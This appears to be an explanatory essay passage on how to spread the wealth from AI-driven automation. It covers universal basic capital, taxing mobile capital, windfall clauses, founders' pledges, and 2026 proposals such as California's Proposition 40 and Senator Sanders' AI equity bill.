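Giving people their own capital, which Growiec and colleagues call universal basic capital, would make them less dependent on a fund's managers. In one version they describe, large companies would transfer part of their shares to a public fund, which would issue everyone an equal number of "supershares". Unlike a basic income, payments from these shares would automatically rise with the return on capital.

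Growiec and colleagues argue that people should not be able to sell or accumulate these holdings, because ownership would otherwise become concentrated again. Russia's experience supports this argument. In 1992, the government began giving citizens vouchers they could exchange for shares in state companies. Many people sold theirs cheaply, and a small number of buyers gained control of valuable businesses.

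However, a ban on selling would limit what people could do with their capital. The journalist in the earlier example could sell her shares to start a newspaper, but someone with supershares would have only the yearly income. A compromise would be to let people sell part of their capital, or to give them more at several points in their lives. Trammell and Patel consider a maximum spending rate because people who used up their capital in an automated economy could leave their descendants with nothing.

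### Why owners could move their capital

Most governments already tax income from capital less than wages. Trammell and Patel think the main reason is that owners can invest abroad without moving there themselves. They expect full automation to make capital even more mobile, which would lower the tax rate on capital that raises the most revenue.

One reason is that machines will need replacing sooner. An owner can't easily ship a factory abroad, but she can let it wear out and build the next one elsewhere. Equipment has traditionally depreciated by 5 to 10% a year, which means it takes about 7 to 14 years to lose half its value. The graphics chips used for AI depreciate by about 30% a year, so they lose half their value in about two years.

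Automated factories also wouldn't need skilled workers nearby, so owners could build them almost anywhere with materials and power. Trammell and Patel add that owners might eventually put machines in international waters or in space, where they would be harder to tax.

An agreement between countries to tax capital would help, but a few missing countries could undermine it. Suppose countries with 90% of the world's capital take half of a 10% return in tax, and the rest take nothing. If all owners reinvest all their after-tax returns in the untaxed countries, those countries will have more capital than the taxed ones within ten years.

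Trammell and Patel give one example of a large country forcing a smaller one to cooperate. In 2010, the United States threatened a 30% tax on payments to foreign banks that didn't report their American customers, and Switzerland gave up its banking secrecy. The threat worked because Swiss banks needed American business more than the United States needed them. An automated tax haven that had attracted most new investment would be in a much stronger position than Switzerland was. Trammell and Patel hope that AI might help governments detect cheating and commit to punishing it, but they call this hope tenuous.

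A country acting alone could tax its residents on what they own anywhere in the world, instead of taxing the machines within its borders. To avoid the tax, owners would have to leave the country themselves, which people are much less willing to do than move their machines. This works only if the government can find out what they own abroad. Growiec and colleagues mention another option, basing a company's payments on its sales in the country. A company that wants French customers can't avoid a tax on French sales by moving its data centres. But the tax base would shrink if, after automation, companies sold mostly to each other and to a few owners.

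### Whether taxing capital would hurt workers

Albrecht objects that workers might pay for a capital tax even if every country adopted it. Savers want a certain return after tax. If they don't get it, they spend their money instead of investing it, so fewer machines get built. Each remaining machine earns more, but workers have less equipment, so their wages fall.

Suppose savers require a 4% return after tax, capital wears out at 5% a year and earns a third of income, and the elasticity of substitution (*σ*) is 1. A 20% tax on the return means that capital must earn 5% before tax instead of 4%. In the long run, output and wages fall by about 5%. For every $100 of original output, workers lose $3.42 in wages and the government collects $3.16. Workers would end up slightly worse off even if they received all the revenue.

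This is a good argument against relying on capital taxes while most people live on wages. It weakens as wages shrink, because workers have less to lose. Under full automation, the main drawback is slower growth. If capital returns 10% and owners reinvest 70% of what they have after tax, a 20% tax paid out as a basic income cuts growth from 7% to 5.6% a year. After 50 years, the economy is about half as large as it would have been without the tax. But the poorer half of the population gets 12% of income instead of 3%, so it has about twice as much money. The poorer half would be better off without the tax only after more than a century.

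The public fund slows growth just as much if it pays out its whole return, because people spend money that private owners would mostly have reinvested. A fund that reinvested as much as private owners do would not slow growth, but its payments would start much lower.

A tax on economic rent, such as monopoly profit, avoids much of the problem. In Jackson and Kanik's model, a monopolist that must give up half its profit still earns the most by producing the same amount as before. Very high rates could still discourage companies from doing the research that might earn them a monopoly.

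### Slowing the growth of large fortunes

Governments could also narrow the gap between what rich and ordinary investors earn. Trammell and Patel suggest letting banks invest deposits in a wider range of assets, with deposit insurance covering the extra risk. They also suggest making it easier for fast-growing companies to list their shares, or harder for them to stay private. These measures need little international agreement, but they do nothing for people with no savings. Deposit insurance would leave taxpayers with the losses when risky investments failed.

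A minimum spending rule, like the one that already applies to American foundations, would limit how fast individuals' fortunes grow. If large fortunes earned 10% a year and the government wanted them to grow no faster than 4%, their owners would have to spend at least 6% of their wealth each year. Trammell and Patel describe this as a clumsy 100% tax on saving above a certain level, but one that is easier to sell politically because it needn't be called a tax.

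Unlike a tax, the rule would require some owners to spend billions every year, and they might spend them on television channels or election campaigns. They could also count something close to investment as spending, such as research that benefits their own companies. The definition of spending would need to exclude both.

Antitrust law might prevent some of these fortunes by keeping AI cheap, but it would not change who owned the rest of the capital. Trammell and Patel cite an almost opposite proposal by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which countries would merge their leading AI projects into a few large companies, or even one. The public could invest in these companies, and the government would regulate them like utilities. This would spread the profits more widely than private companies do, but only among people who could afford shares, and it would concentrate control of AI further.

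### Promises by companies and founders

In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and co-authors proposed a windfall clause, a binding promise by an AI company to give away part of its profits if they ever became enormous. Making the promise early would cost a company little, because most companies will never earn that much. The clause is voluntary, so it requires no legislation.

Suppose a clause requires a company to pay 1% of the part of its annual profit that falls between 0.1% and 1% of world output, and 20% of the part between 1% and 10%. World output is about $110 trillion, so payments would begin at a profit of $110 billion. At its current pace, Nvidia earns about $261 billion a year and would owe $1.5 billion. A company that earned 5% of world output, or $5.5 trillion, would owe about $890 billion, roughly enough to pay everyone in extreme poverty $3 a day for a year.

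The owners could try to escape the clause by moving the business to a new company that had never signed it. A court might stop them, but the clause would be most valuable when the company was richest and hardest to sue. Companies can also change such promises. In 2019, OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything above that going to its non-profit parent. It dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025 and gave the non-profit about a quarter of the shares instead.

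Founders' pledges rely even more on goodwill. When Anthropic's seven founders pledged 80% of their wealth in January 2026, Forbes estimated that each had $3.7 billion, so the pledge was worth about $21 billion. By the November listing, it was worth $112 billion. Fore reports criticism that most signers of an older promise, the Giving Pledge, have not yet followed through. Fore also reports that the investor Peter Thiel encouraged Elon Musk to abandon his. A founder can make a pledge much more reliable by giving the shares away irrevocably.

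Even if the Anthropic founders keep their promise in full, it will do little to reduce the concentration of wealth. At the listing price, the promised $112 billion is about 0.06% of American household wealth, or $330 per American, and each founder would still have about $4 billion.

### Limiting what money can buy

A country that couldn't redistribute wealth could still try to separate it from political power. In the United States, the main obstacle is a 1976 Supreme Court ruling that limits on campaign spending violate free speech. Congress can require donors to reveal their names, and governments can fund candidates' campaigns, but neither stops a billionaire from spending more. Spending limits would also do little about owners who influence a government because it needs their technology.

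A government could also reserve a share of some scarce goods for each person. Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks* reports that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, now favours "universal basic compute", which would give everyone access to some of AI's computing power. In the earlier example, a patient had to pay $20 an hour for a health adviser because an investor would pay that much for the same chips. With her own allowance of computing, she could use the adviser without matching the investor's price. She would also have capital if she owned the chips, but a government or company that only gave her access could take it away.

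### Proposals at the end of 2026

California came closest to taxing large fortunes directly with Proposition 40, which would have imposed a one-time 5% tax on the wealth of anyone worth more than $1 billion. The union behind it expected it to raise $100 billion. According to the Hoover Institution's *CA Decides*, 90% of the money would have gone to health care and the rest to education and food assistance. The tax would have applied to people who lived in the state at the start of 2026, so that billionaires couldn't avoid it by moving away, although the California Budget Center expected them to challenge that rule in court.

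Voters rejected California's wealth tax in November by 52.8% to 47.2%, according to *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California's wealth tax. It worked* (Hwang, 2026). Opponents spent $378 million, more than ten times what supporters spent. That was less than 0.4% of what the tax would have cost billionaires, so it was worth spending if it raised the chance of defeat by 0.4 percentage points. Opposition from Governor Gavin Newsom, the state's largest teachers' union and Planned Parenthood also contributed to the result. They opposed the tax partly because a single payment would not fix the state's budget.

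A one-time 5% tax would not have stopped fortunes from growing either, because a fortune that grows by 8% a year makes up the loss in about eight months.

Californians also narrowly approved Proposition 42, which bans future state taxes on financial assets. Only another popular vote can undo it, according to ABC News' *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* (2026). The union plans to try again in 2028, but the ban makes that harder.

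Taxes on high incomes did much better. California extended one on incomes above $371,000, Washington's voters kept a 9.9% tax on household income above $1 million, and Colorado's voters adopted an 8.4% rate above the same level. Legislatures in Hawaii, Maine and Rhode Island also passed new taxes on million-dollar incomes. But a founder whose shares rise by $10 billion has no taxable income from that gain until she sells, so these taxes miss most of the growth in the largest fortunes.

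In June, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that would give the public half of every AI company with more than $200 million in annual sales. The companies would hand over shares instead of cash, and a seven-person commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would vote those shares, according to Newsday. Fortune (2026) reports that Sanders values the resulting fund at $7 trillion and expects a 5% dividend to pay every American about $1,000 a year.

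The payment is optimistic. To pay a 5% dividend on the public's half, the companies would have to pay all their shareholders a total of $700 billion a year, well over twice what Nvidia earns. Anthropic is still making a loss. The fund would probably have to sell shares to make the payments, and would then shrink like the generous fund in the example. At $7 trillion, the fund would also start out equal to only about 4% of American household wealth.

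The bill would spread ownership but give a seven-member commission half the votes in the country's largest AI companies. The Washington Examiner's *Sanders AI plan would create seven-member commission with vast influence over economy* raises this concern. A president who could fill the commission with allies would gain another way to control the companies, besides the government contracts and blacklists that the Pentagon has already used against Anthropic.

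President Trump has also shown interest in public stakes in AI companies, according to PYMNTS's *Both Left and Right in Washington Eye Public Equity Stakes* (2026). He said in June he would meet AI executives to discuss "giving back" to the public, and predicted the public would become "very rich" (Fortune, 2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren has called for new taxes on wealth and data centres.

AI companies have also made proposals. In April, OpenAI published a plan that included a public wealth fund, taxes on the returns from AI and on automated labour, and a four-day working week. But Sanders told NPR that Altman "was not enthusiastic" when the two discussed public ownership. A company can support a public fund in general but oppose giving the fund half its shares.

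In June, Amodei called for a basic income if AI permanently reduces demand for workers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income* (2026). He proposed funding it with a tax on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax. In January, he had warned other billionaires that if they didn't support a good tax, they would get "a bad version designed by a mob". Anthropic has also published a list of policies for different speeds of change, with taxes on automation if change is moderate and public wealth funds if it is faster, but it says these are not necessarily its own positions.

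Other billionaires prefer measures that would leave their fortunes intact. Musk wants the federal government to send everyone a "universal high income", which he thinks won't cause inflation because robots will produce so much. Jeff Bezos wants the poorer half of earners to pay no federal income tax, which would help people with jobs but not people who no longer earned wages.
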